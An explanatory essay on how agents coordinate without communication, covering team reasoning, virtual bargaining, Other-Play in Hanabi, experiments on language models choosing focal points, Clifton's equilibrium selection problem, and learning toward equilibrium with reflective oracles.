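The choice of high is surprisingly hard to derive from best responses alone. Ann should choose high if she thinks the chance that Bob will do so is above 1/11, and the same holds for Bob. But if each expects the other to choose low, low is the best response for both, and common belief in rationality doesn't rule this out. Adding a little private noise to what each player knows about the payoffs would select high, as in a global game, but people see that high is the answer without any noise.

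Level-k reasoning does lead players to choose high. A level-0 player chooses at random, so a level-1 player expects a payoff of 5 from high and 0.5 from low. She therefore chooses high, as do players at every higher level. But as in the stag hunt, this result depends entirely on how the level-0 player is assumed to choose.

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed that people sometimes use *team reasoning*, in which each person asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other person will do?" Ann ranks the four combinations of actions, sees that the best is for both to choose high, and does her part by choosing high. She doesn't have to predict Bob's choice first, so the regress never starts.

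But Ann has to believe that Bob is reasoning in the same way. In the stag hunt, Ann will join if she uses team reasoning, because 4 each is the best result for the pair. If she thinks Bob reasons as a member of the team with probability w and otherwise works alone, she should join only if w is above 3/4, the familiar threshold. Bacharach treated "we" as a part of a player's frame that only some situations bring to mind. Bob may or may not see himself and Ann as a team, much as he may or may not have noticed the grain.

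A third proposal is *virtual bargaining*, which Nick Chater, Hossam Zeitoun and Tigran Melkonyan set out in 2022. Each player imagines what the two would agree on if they could talk, and then carries out his side of that agreement. In Hi-Lo, they would readily agree to choose Hi. Virtual bargaining differs from team reasoning mainly when interests conflict, because a team reasoner looks only for what is best for the pair, while a bargainer keeps his own interests and can turn down a deal that is bad for him.

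### Evidence for the three accounts

The best direct comparison of level-k and team reasoning comes from two experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, that Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden published in 2010. Some participants picked an option from a short list, others guessed what a partner had picked, and others tried to choose the same option as their partner. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reprints the results as a benchmark for AI systems. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. For a list of five, it is 1 if people choose at random and 5 if everyone gives the same answer.

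| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In a level-k account, people coordinate by predicting what others would pick. That fits Nottingham, where people who guessed converged nearly as well as those who tried to coordinate. It doesn't fit Amsterdam, where the guesses were scattered but people trying to coordinate still chose the same option. Aharon and colleagues had a language model classify the answers. When the aim was to coordinate, the Amsterdam participants shifted towards the option that lacked a feature all the others shared, which suggests how they managed to match. Choosing that option can be a good rule for a pair even if neither person likes it. Bardsley and his colleagues concluded that people use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the context.

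A signalling game that Jennifer Misyak, Takao Noguchi and Chater reported in 2016 supports virtual bargaining. One player could see which boxes held bananas and which held scorpions, and could mark boxes for a partner who had to open some. The same mark had to mean "open this" in one round and "avoid this" in another, depending on how many markers were available and what the boxes held. Pairs often switched the mark's meaning without agreeing to, as if they had discussed what would work best. Team reasoning explains this equally well, since the players wanted the same thing.

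The ten-cent experiment is hard for both theories to explain. Two people who could talk would surely settle a ten-cent difference in seconds, and a team would hardly care which member got the extra dime. An imagined agreement helps only if both people imagine the same one, and even a small conflict of interest seems to give them two plausible agreements to imagine.

### Levers without labels

Designers of artificial agents can't assume that their agents share a human sense of what stands out, and the standard training method makes this problem worse. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. In *self-play*, it learns this way with a copy of itself as its partner. The two copies develop habits that work well together but may make no sense to any other partner.

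*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of training agents separately so that they work well together the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and gets 1 every time with its own copy, but a separately trained agent will probably have settled on a different one. If both choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, whereas they earn 0.9 for certain by both pulling the 0.9 lever.

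Bacharach's condition gives the same answer. Both players can read the payoffs, and "the lever that pays less" describes one lever, while "a lever that pays 1" describes nine that differ only in their arbitrary labels.

*Other-Play* is a training method that finds such answers. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average reward when the two agents follow the policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that makes J as large as possible. Other-Play instead maximises

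the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a shuffle of the nine equal levers. An agent can't build up a private habit of pulling the third lever if its partner's third lever is a different one in every round of training. Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with any other method.

They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. A hint about blue cards should work just like a hint about red ones, so the relabellings are the permutations of the colours. The table compares agents playing with their training partners and with agents from separate training runs.

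| Training method | With own partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The ordinary self-play agents play almost perfectly with their own partners but very badly with other agents' partners. In one case, an agent gave a new partner a colour hint meaning "discard your first card", but the partner took it to mean "play your second card".

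Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and worse in 3.

Hu and colleagues also trained agents by level-k reasoning, but these agents scored below 3 with separately trained partners at every level from 1 to 5. The reason can be seen in the lever game, where a level-1 agent that expects a random partner gets 0.1 on average from a lever worth 1 and only 0.09 from the odd one, so neither it nor any higher-level agent ever pulls the odd lever.

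### Agreeing on how to break ties

Other-Play works when only one policy is best. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that more than one policy can be best. Its example is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents get 1 if they pick the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other picked.

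In the first round the agents can only choose at random. If they happen to match, they can both refer to the lever they pulled. They can now coordinate for certain, but in two ways, since both can repeat their choice or both can switch. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

Either rule earns 0.5 on average over the two rounds when both agents follow it. Other-Play may teach an agent either one, so the agents avoid an arbitrary choice between levers but still make one between rules. If one agent repeats and the other switches, they will always choose different levers after a successful first round, so together they average −0.5.

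Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking function, which gives each policy a number and selects the policy with the highest. They prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is the best possible method when agents share an algorithm but no labels. In their experiments, they used a fixed random neural network to generate the numbers, and separately trained agents scored close to the best possible average. But both designers had to use the same random network. If they can agree on that, they could almost as well have agreed on which lever to choose, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the usual statement of the problem doesn't capture its purpose.

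They suggest letting designers share only high-level ideas, such as "repeat what worked", and not code or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

Sometimes no tie-break looks natural. In another of their games, one agent has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two agents distinguishable. If they fail to match at first, Other-Play has one of them switch levers while the other stays, but the extra task has no bearing on which one should switch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both to choose at random until they match, although this earns less under the official objective. Pedestrians who block each other's way have the opposite problem, since they need to choose different actions. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist interviewed on the podcast AXRP, thinks the best they can do without a convention is to choose sides at random until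 they differ.

The symmetries raise a similar difficulty. Other-Play needs a list of these symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and Hu and colleagues supplied it by hand. Two designers with different lists would train their agents to ignore different distinctions.

Later researchers have made zero-shot coordination much more reliable where the symmetries are clear. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes networks built to treat interchangeable options alike, so two networks trained separately both settle on the 0.9 lever. In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random, which prevents it from reading private meanings into them. Agents trained with the best recent methods score above 24 in Hanabi with separately trained partners, close to what the 2020 agents scored with the partners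 they had trained with.

### Two models, each with a natural convention

Coordinating without communication may be easier for language models, because they have all learned from human writing and so may share a sense of what stands out. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with small games, including one about a cat and a dog.

Ann sees whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, and Bob has to name the animal. They get 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Ann can switch a light on or leave it off, which costs nothing, or she can remove the wall for 5 so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also end the game for a small sum. Switching the light on could mean "cat" or "dog", and either convention works perfectly if both players use it. If q is the chance that Bob reads the light as Ann intends, signalling is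 worth 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, on average. Removing the wall guarantees them 5, so Ann should use the light only if q is above 3/4. Without an agreed convention q is 1/2, so she should remove the wall.

Many of the models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, then decided that "on" would usually mean "cat". Its partner, GPT-5.2, called it natural for "on" to mean "dog". Several models turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, which gave their partners no information.

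A model doesn't necessarily do better when it plays with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time when its instructions didn't specify the partner. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time and always turned the light on. It acted as if it had a natural convention that its copy would share, although it had no such convention.

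Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option, unlike the larger models. More reasoning had mixed effects. It made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Some models were asked to write a program for playing both roles, and the programs often relied on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but programmers also write "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and the models disagreed about which order to apply to what. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

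Labels and payoffs can also favor different choices. In another game, the agents could meet at a lever with a payoff of 1.01, slightly higher than any other, or at one marked with a big red arrow. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while those written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Both rules are sensible, but an agent that follows one will never meet an agent that follows the other.

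Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of principles to the instructions, telling the agents to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. This is roughly the idea behind Other-Play, put into words. The table shows average scores for two models, each playing with a copy of itself. The repeated game has ten rounds with the same payoffs, so the players can work out a convention as they go.

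| | Without the principles | With the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one round | −0.75 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.2, one round | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, ten rounds | 95.80 | 50.00 |
| GPT-5.2, ten rounds | 82.71 | 50.00 |

The principles made the single round safe but roughly halved the models' score over ten rounds, because the models gave up points to reveal the answer every time instead of establishing a convention. Hayler and colleagues think such caution is the better of the two failings. That is plausible when a mismatch results in a collision, but less so when the agents will meet again and an early mistake does little harm.

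### What stands out to a model and to a person

Aharon and colleagues asked language models the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham 90 times each, with the options in different orders. The table shows scores for the instruction to coordinate. Each model score pools several large models from the same family.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
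| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from one family therefore match each other about as well as people do, or slightly better. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, the models still matched each other about as well as people did in Amsterdam, but clearly less well than people did in Nottingham.

Longer reasoning didn't help here either. In its logs, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made increasingly elaborate arguments but often ended up choosing whichever option came first. The experimenters had randomized the order of the options, so this was a poor way to match a partner whose list might begin differently.

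A high score shows that the members of a group agree with each other, but not that they would agree with anyone outside it. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match mostly chose Florida. When the instructions recommended an option of a different kind from the rest, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They scored close to the maximum of 5 under two of the three instructions. A person and a model would each do well with their own kind but would usually fail to match each other.

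Another question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people guessing a partner's choice picked 2000, but many models picked 1979, the only prime number. In Bacharach's terms, both options are unique under some description, and the models overestimated the chance that a partner would think of prime numbers.

Telling a model about its partner can close some of this gap. When the instructions described both players as people from Nottingham and asked the models to choose based on what such people would like, the models nearly always chose Saturday night from a list of times of the week, as people do. The same instructions didn't help with Florida.

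Models have also done well with people in games that offer a stronger cue. Aharon and colleagues used a board game in which two players separately assign each of several discs to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. A game with k discs has 2ᵏ equilibria, and the natural rule is to assign each disc to the nearer player. The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B with recorded choices by students. The model's results were close to those of a program that follows this rule, with average totals of about 32 for the students and 29 for the model. A smaller version of the model earned about as much, but the students averaged only 19 with it.

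In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, a player hints at a card in her partner's hand by showing one of her own. The models did as well as people, and for similar reasons. For instance, they inferred that a hint matching none of the obvious cards probably referred to the remaining one.

### Systems built by different people

In these games a mismatch loses the players a few points. Jesse Clifton, a researcher who studies conflict between AI systems, argued in 2020 that the same problem could be far more serious for powerful systems that different companies or governments build separately. He treats the builders as players in a larger game, in which each builder's move is to deploy an agent. The *equilibrium selection problem* is that even if all the builders agree on what counts as a fair outcome, many pairs of agents may achieve it, and an agent from one pair may do very badly with an agent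 from another.

Clifton adds a *prior selection problem*. Agents with private information have to start from some probabilities about each other, and separately built agents may start from different ones. In his example, one agent demands resources and threatens serious damage if the other refuses, and it may or may not have bound itself to carry out the threat.

Suppose that the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should give in if it thinks the chance of a binding threat is above 0.2. The threatener puts this chance at 0.3 and assumes that the target does too, so it expects the target to give in and binds itself. But the target puts the chance at 0.1 and refuses, and the threatener then carries out the threat, which neither side wanted. If both had started from 0.3, the target would have given in, and if both had started from 0.1, the threatener wouldn't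 have bound itself. Each agent reasons correctly from its own starting point. Clifton notes that the agents might even disagree about which game they are playing, as in a hypergame.

He doesn't think the builders need to agree on everything. They could settle in advance how their agents will bargain in the most dangerous encounters, and how the agents will derive probabilities from evidence both can see.

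Critics have objected that builders who could coordinate this closely would build one agent together. Clifton's defenders answer that there may be good reasons to have many agents, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. Builders may also be able to agree on a few procedures without foreseeing every situation in which their agents will meet. That answer seems right, and people also coordinate this way when they follow a few traffic rules and improvise a good deal.

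Another objection is that both problems are just cases of not knowing enough about one's partner. On this view, talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for ideal reasoners, and it would be better to build agents that can cope with partners they have misjudged. Clifton hopes the formal treatment will lead to practical methods, and he thinks it shows that careful probabilistic reasoning doesn't remove the problem.

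Oesterheld doubts the more optimistic reply that sufficiently capable AI systems will work out how to coordinate by themselves. People have had many generations for successful conventions to displace unsuccessful ones, while two AI systems may face each other for the first time with a great deal at stake. He also points out that in a bad equilibrium, every agent is already responding as well as it can to the others, so even an agent that is extremely good at responding to its surroundings can be stuck there.

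## Whether agents can learn their way to a fixed point

Agents who meet only once have to coordinate on what they already believe, but agents who meet many times can also watch each other and adjust. The simplest adjustment is a best response to the other's last move, which led Holmes and Moriarty to cycle through the same choices. An agent can also learn from the whole history of play. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under one condition, agents who learn this way reach an equilibrium.

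### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob play the same game forever. Each knows his or her own payoffs, sees every past action, and cares less about later rounds. A strategy is now a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Ann starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies Bob might be using. She revises it after each round and always plays a best response to her current beliefs. Bob does the same. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs or to think the other is rational.

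An agent's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives some positive probability, however small, to the other agent's actual strategy. If both priors meet this condition, both agents' predictions become arbitrarily accurate. From some round onwards, their behaviour is close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which neither could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

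Ann's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives Bob's real strategy a probability w greater than zero. Her prediction errors over the whole game, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, then add up to at most ln(1/w) on average. If w is one in a thousand, this limit is about 6.9. Suppose Bob joins with probability 0.9 in some round and Ann thinks the chance is 0.5. This error adds 0.37 to the total, so she can expect to make it in no more than about 19 rounds, however long they play. Without a grain of truth, an agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

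Ann learns only about situations that come up, so she may remain wrong about how Bob would respond to moves she never tries. The result still holds, because if we replace Bob's responses to those moves with the ones Ann expects, and Ann's responses to Bob's untried moves with the ones he expects, the new pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium that an observer couldn't tell from the original pair.

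### A family of grudges

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated the condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. A *grim trigger* strategy cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Let g_t be the version that also starts defecting after round t even if nobody has defected, and let g_∞ be the version that never defects first.

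Suppose Ann is sure that Bob is using some strategy in this family. Once either of them has defected, every strategy in the family defects forever, so she should too. Until then, she only has to decide when to defect first. For example, if she thinks Bob will very probably defect in round 10, she may do best to defect in round 9. Whatever her prior, her best plan is a grim trigger from the same family. So if Bob's prior gives every strategy in the family some probability, it must contain a grain of truth about her.

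The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they learn. Suppose each round matters 90 percent as much as the one before, and Ann is nearly certain that Bob either uses g_∞, with probability w, or defects from the start. Endless cooperation is worth 10 to her and cooperating with a defector loses her 1, so cooperating gives her 10w − (1 − w) on average. Defecting at once gives her 2w on average, so she should cooperate if w is above 1/9.

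If Ann's w is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/20, she cooperates in the first round, he defects, and both defect forever after. From the second round on, each predicts the other perfectly, and they are in equilibrium. Bob has learned that Ann was willing to cooperate, but too late to benefit from it.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to come by

The grim triggers are a tiny family of strategies, and nobody has a good reason to be sure that a stranger is using one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe two simple approaches that don't help. If Ann and Bob are each certain of the other's strategy and both are right, the condition holds, but they have nothing to learn. If they allow for every possible strategy, there are too many for a prior to give each one a positive probability. They need a family that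 is rich enough to be plausible and still contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its members the other is using.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 why such families are rare. His argument is easiest to see in matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match. Suppose Ann learns by a definite rule that determines from the history which side she shows next. Bob could use a rule that works out which side Ann's rule will show and shows the other. His rule is only a small change to hers. If Bob's prior has a grain of truth, it includes Ann's rule. If both agents also consider the same kinds of strategy, with small changes allowed, Ann's prior includes Bob's rule. She should then learn to predict him and start winning. But his rule beats hers in every round, so she can't have learned to predict it.

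Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of difficulty to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. For a single agent, the assumption that its prior includes the truth may be unrealistic, but it is usually consistent. When agents learn about each other, the assumption can contradict itself.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reports a 2022 result by Thomas Norman. Norman required agents to predict and respond well only in the situations that actually arise, which removes the contradiction in many games. It remains in games where every player suffers from being predictable. These are the games in which, for every player, the best payoff she can get from a definite action that the other player foresees and best responds to is smaller than the lowest payoff to which the other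 can hold her.

| Game | Best payoff from a definite action the other foresees | Lowest payoff the other can hold her to |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 |
| Chicken | 7 | 2 |

Only matching pennies fails the test. In that game, Holmes wants to stop Moriarty from predicting his choice, whereas Ann wants Bob to foresee that she will join the hunt. The problem is therefore less severe for agents who are trying to coordinate.

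In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a second obstacle in games like matching pennies. Suppose each player's payoffs change by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. A rational player randomises only if she expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails, which now has probability zero, so neither player randomises. If each learned to predict the other, Ann would match Bob's next coin and Bob would avoid matching hers, which can't both happen. At least one of them must therefore fail to learn to predict the other or fail to act rationally.

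### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

Both obstacles concern agents who don't randomize their actions. Holmes and Moriarty had a fixed point once they could randomize, and in 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to include randomization in agents' reasoning about each other.

In this approach, agents are programs that can toss coins. If Ann's program predicts Bob's by running it, and his runs hers, neither ever finishes. Computer scientists have long studied imaginary devices called *oracles*, which answer questions that no program can answer by itself, such as whether another program will ever finish. Usually, programs with an oracle can learn about programs without one, but they need a stronger oracle to learn about programs like themselves. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

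A query consists of a program T, an input x, an output such as "heads", and a number p between 0 and 1. It amounts to the question "Is the probability that T shows heads on input x greater than p?" The oracle follows these rules:

1. If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.
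4. If T sometimes runs forever without an output, the oracle shares out the missing probability among the possible outputs, so that the total is 1, and answers accordingly.

Suppose a contrary program asks the oracle whether its own chance of showing heads is greater than 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own text.) Let r be the chance that the oracle answers yes, so the program shows heads with probability 1 − r. If r is less than 1/2, heads is more likely than tails, so the oracle should always answer yes, which would make r equal to 1. If r is more than 1/2, the oracle should always answer no, which would make r equal to 0. Only r = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then shows heads exactly half the time, the one case where the oracle is free to randomise.

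An ordinary oracle would face a liar's paradox here. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle can answer every query about every program consistently. Their proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the Kakutani theorem that Nash used. The oracle's freedom to randomise at exact ties serves the same purpose as the two straight lines that cross in Holmes and Moriarty's square.

With the oracle, Ann can predict Bob without running his program. She asks whether his chance of joining is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the range that remains. She can also use the oracle to choose. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of two actions to her, on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program that outputs a with probability

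½ [V(a) − V(b) + 1]

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If a is better, the answer is yes and she takes a. If b is better, the answer is no and she takes b. If they tie, the oracle's random answer decides for her.

This last case produces mixed equilibria. If Holmes and Moriarty both choose this way, the only consistent answers lead to their mixed equilibrium.

### A family that contains its own best responses

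Wyeth and colleagues consider every strategy that a program with access to one particular reflective oracle can carry out. This family includes every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, and it has the two properties that the grim triggers had on a small scale.

If Ann's beliefs about Bob are ones that a program with the oracle can calculate, a best response to them is also in the family, because she can find it with the method above. The family also contains a *dominant mixture*, a single strategy ζ that represents complete openness about what Bob might do. For every strategy π in the family there is a positive number c such that, for every sequence of actions,

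probability under ζ ≥ c × probability under π

Ann can therefore use ζ as her model of Bob, and it will contain a grain of truth whichever member of the family he uses. If both agents do this, each plays a best response to ζ. Those best responses are in the family, so each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the other. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and the two agents approach a Nash equilibrium of any repeated game with computable payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer posed the problem in 1993, and according to Wyeth and colleagues the first non-trivial solution took 22 years.

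In repeated matching pennies, if Ann and Bob care little about later rounds, they end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise, and neither of them was trying to.

The construction avoids Nachbar's result because his proof assumes that every random strategy in the family has a deterministic stand-in, which always chooses actions that the random one takes with more than some minimum probability. Some random strategies here have no such stand-in. One of them, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program on a list of all programs, so every deterministic strategy eventually chooses an action that this random strategy would never take. Foster and Young's argument does not apply here because it needs payoffs that can be any real number, and the payoffs here must be computable. The way the oracle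 treats programs that never finish also influences Ann's beliefs, enough to make heads and tails exactly equally good to her.

### Learning the game as well as the player

So far we have assumed that Ann knows the rules of the game. If she doesn't, careful Bayesian reasoning can keep her from learning them. For example, if she thinks that joining a hunt will probably get her killed, she never joins and so never finds out whether she was right.

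*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes an agent explore more. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were certainly true, and then draws again. If Ann thinks there is a one in ten chance that hunting is safe and worthwhile, she acts on that hypothesis about one time in ten until evidence changes her estimate.

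Wyeth and colleagues prove that when agents do this over a suitably wide range of hypotheses, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1, for any ε > 0. This holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat, and the agents don't have to know at the start that other agents exist.

The strategies in this theorem are *limit-computable*. A program can produce guesses that converge on what such a strategy does, but there is never a way to tell how close the latest guess is. The theorem also gives no bound on how many rounds the agents need to get near an equilibrium. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with a reflective oracle need unlimited processing power, which no agent inside the world can have. The result seems best read as a proof that mutual learning is not contradictory, which Nachbar's work had put in doubt, rather than as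 a design for an agent.

### Everyone consults the same oracle

A more serious reservation is that agents with different reflective oracles can fail to coordinate. Suppose Ann and Bob each run the program "play a best response to the other's program" in a single stag hunt. A reflective oracle can consistently report any of the game's three equilibria, so Ann's and Bob's oracles may report different ones. If Ann's reports that both join the hunt and Bob's reports that both stay at home, Ann hunts alone.

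Agents that consult the same oracle have therefore already agreed on an equilibrium. Similarly, Treutlein and colleagues' designers could break ties in the same way only by sharing a random network. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, but they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

The reservation has less force against agents who learn. An agent that starts from ζ works out from experience what the other will do, rather than looking it up. The family also includes every ordinary program's strategy, whichever oracle defines the family, so Ann can use her own oracle to learn to predict an ordinary program. But if Bob is learning about her in the same way, his best response may depend on his oracle, and her family isn't guaranteed to include that response. Two agents with different oracles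 could still learn to coordinate, but the theorem no longer shows that they will.

### Agents that also predict themselves

In these models, Ann forms beliefs about Bob and chooses her own action without predicting it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, and the agent predicts its own next action as well as what it will see.

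This lets an agent's own action count as evidence about others. If Ann and Bob are copies of one program, or have arrived at similar ways of thinking, her cooperating suggests that he will too. Suppose she thinks there is a probability s that he will do whatever she does. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, and defecting is worth 2(1 − s), so she should cooperate if s is above 3/4.

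Philosophers call this *evidential* decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. In the rival *causal* theory, an agent considers only what its action brings about. Causal theorists object that Ann's choice can't change Bob's, and whatever he does, she gets 1 more by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theory for agents that belong to the world they reason about, but their mathematics doesn't settle this old dispute.

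For self-predicting agents, the relevant fixed point is a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's behaviour is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with everyone else's. Two copies of an agent that cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be in this equilibrium, though not in a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that self-predicting agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and they use reflective oracles to build agents that have a grain of truth.

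Some agents start with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description of the second agent can reuse much of the first's. So even before seeing any evidence, these agents expect others to resemble them.

The word "subjective" matters here, as it did for self-confirming equilibrium, because an agent may never test some of its beliefs. An agent that always defects never sees what its twin would have done if it had cooperated, so it can go on believing that the twin would have defected anyway.

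### Trained agents that work out whom they are facing

A later experiment from some of the same researchers uses small neural networks instead of ideal reasoners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemma games with the payoffs used above. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half it played a simple program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent they had, because nobody told them.

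The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods the researchers used. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, a network learned to predict the whole course of a game, including its own actions. It then simulated the next 15 rounds and shifted towards the actions that turned out better.

They ended in mutual defection if the researchers told them who their opponents were, or if they trained only against another learner. Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps to find out why:

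1. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to identify each one during a game and adapt to it.
2. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to exploit this. It steered the adaptable agent into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share.
3. When two such exploiters met, each one's attempts to steer the other pushed both towards cooperation, first within a game and then over the course of training.

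An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, which leaves nothing for the opponent to steer.

The third step was less reliable under standard reinforcement learning. Some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection, depending on the random numbers at the start of training. The experiment also covers only one game, and the researchers chose the mix of opponents that produced the result. Still, it shows that agents can reach a good fixed point without an oracle or a built-in theory of how others learn.

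As with Jehiel and Weber's categories, the predicting agents learn from behaviour that their own predictions have shaped, and the outcome is similar. Weis and colleagues show that an equilibrium in which each agent uses a single network does not always exist, but one always exists if agents can choose between networks at random.

Kang applies the older theory to large language models. He argues that a model's answers resemble draws from its beliefs more than exact best responses, much like Thompson sampling. He proves that such agents still come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, though the proof assumes a grain of truth and excludes games like matching pennies. Kang also shows that when agents predict and respond to only the next move, the only guarantee is that they reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is defection.

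He reports that tests with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games supported these predictions. The model always played against itself. The grain-of-truth condition is easiest to meet in self-play, because each player's idea of how a partner might behave comes from the same training as the partner. Pairing models from different developers would be a harder test.

### Rules that know only their own payoffs

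Bayesian learners track an enormous number of hypotheses. Simpler agents might just adjust their behaviour a little at a time in whatever direction seems better. In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied *uncoupled* rules of this kind, in which a player's adjustments may depend on her own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no such rule always leads to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium.

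*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) outlines the argument for a family of three-player games. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities must make another player indifferent, so they depend on that player's payoffs. Suppose Ann's equilibrium probability depends on a number in Bob's payoffs that she can't see. As this number varies, her equilibrium probability takes every value near 1/2, but what she can observe of the others' equilibrium behaviour stays the same. An equilibrium must be a resting point, so her learning rule must keep her at whichever of these values she is at.

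Her rule therefore can't correct her own errors, and the other two players' rules can't correct theirs. For play to settle at the equilibrium from every nearby starting point, a small cloud of starting points has to shrink in volume. The rate at which it shrinks is the sum of the players' tendencies to correct their own errors. Each of these is zero, so the cloud doesn't shrink.

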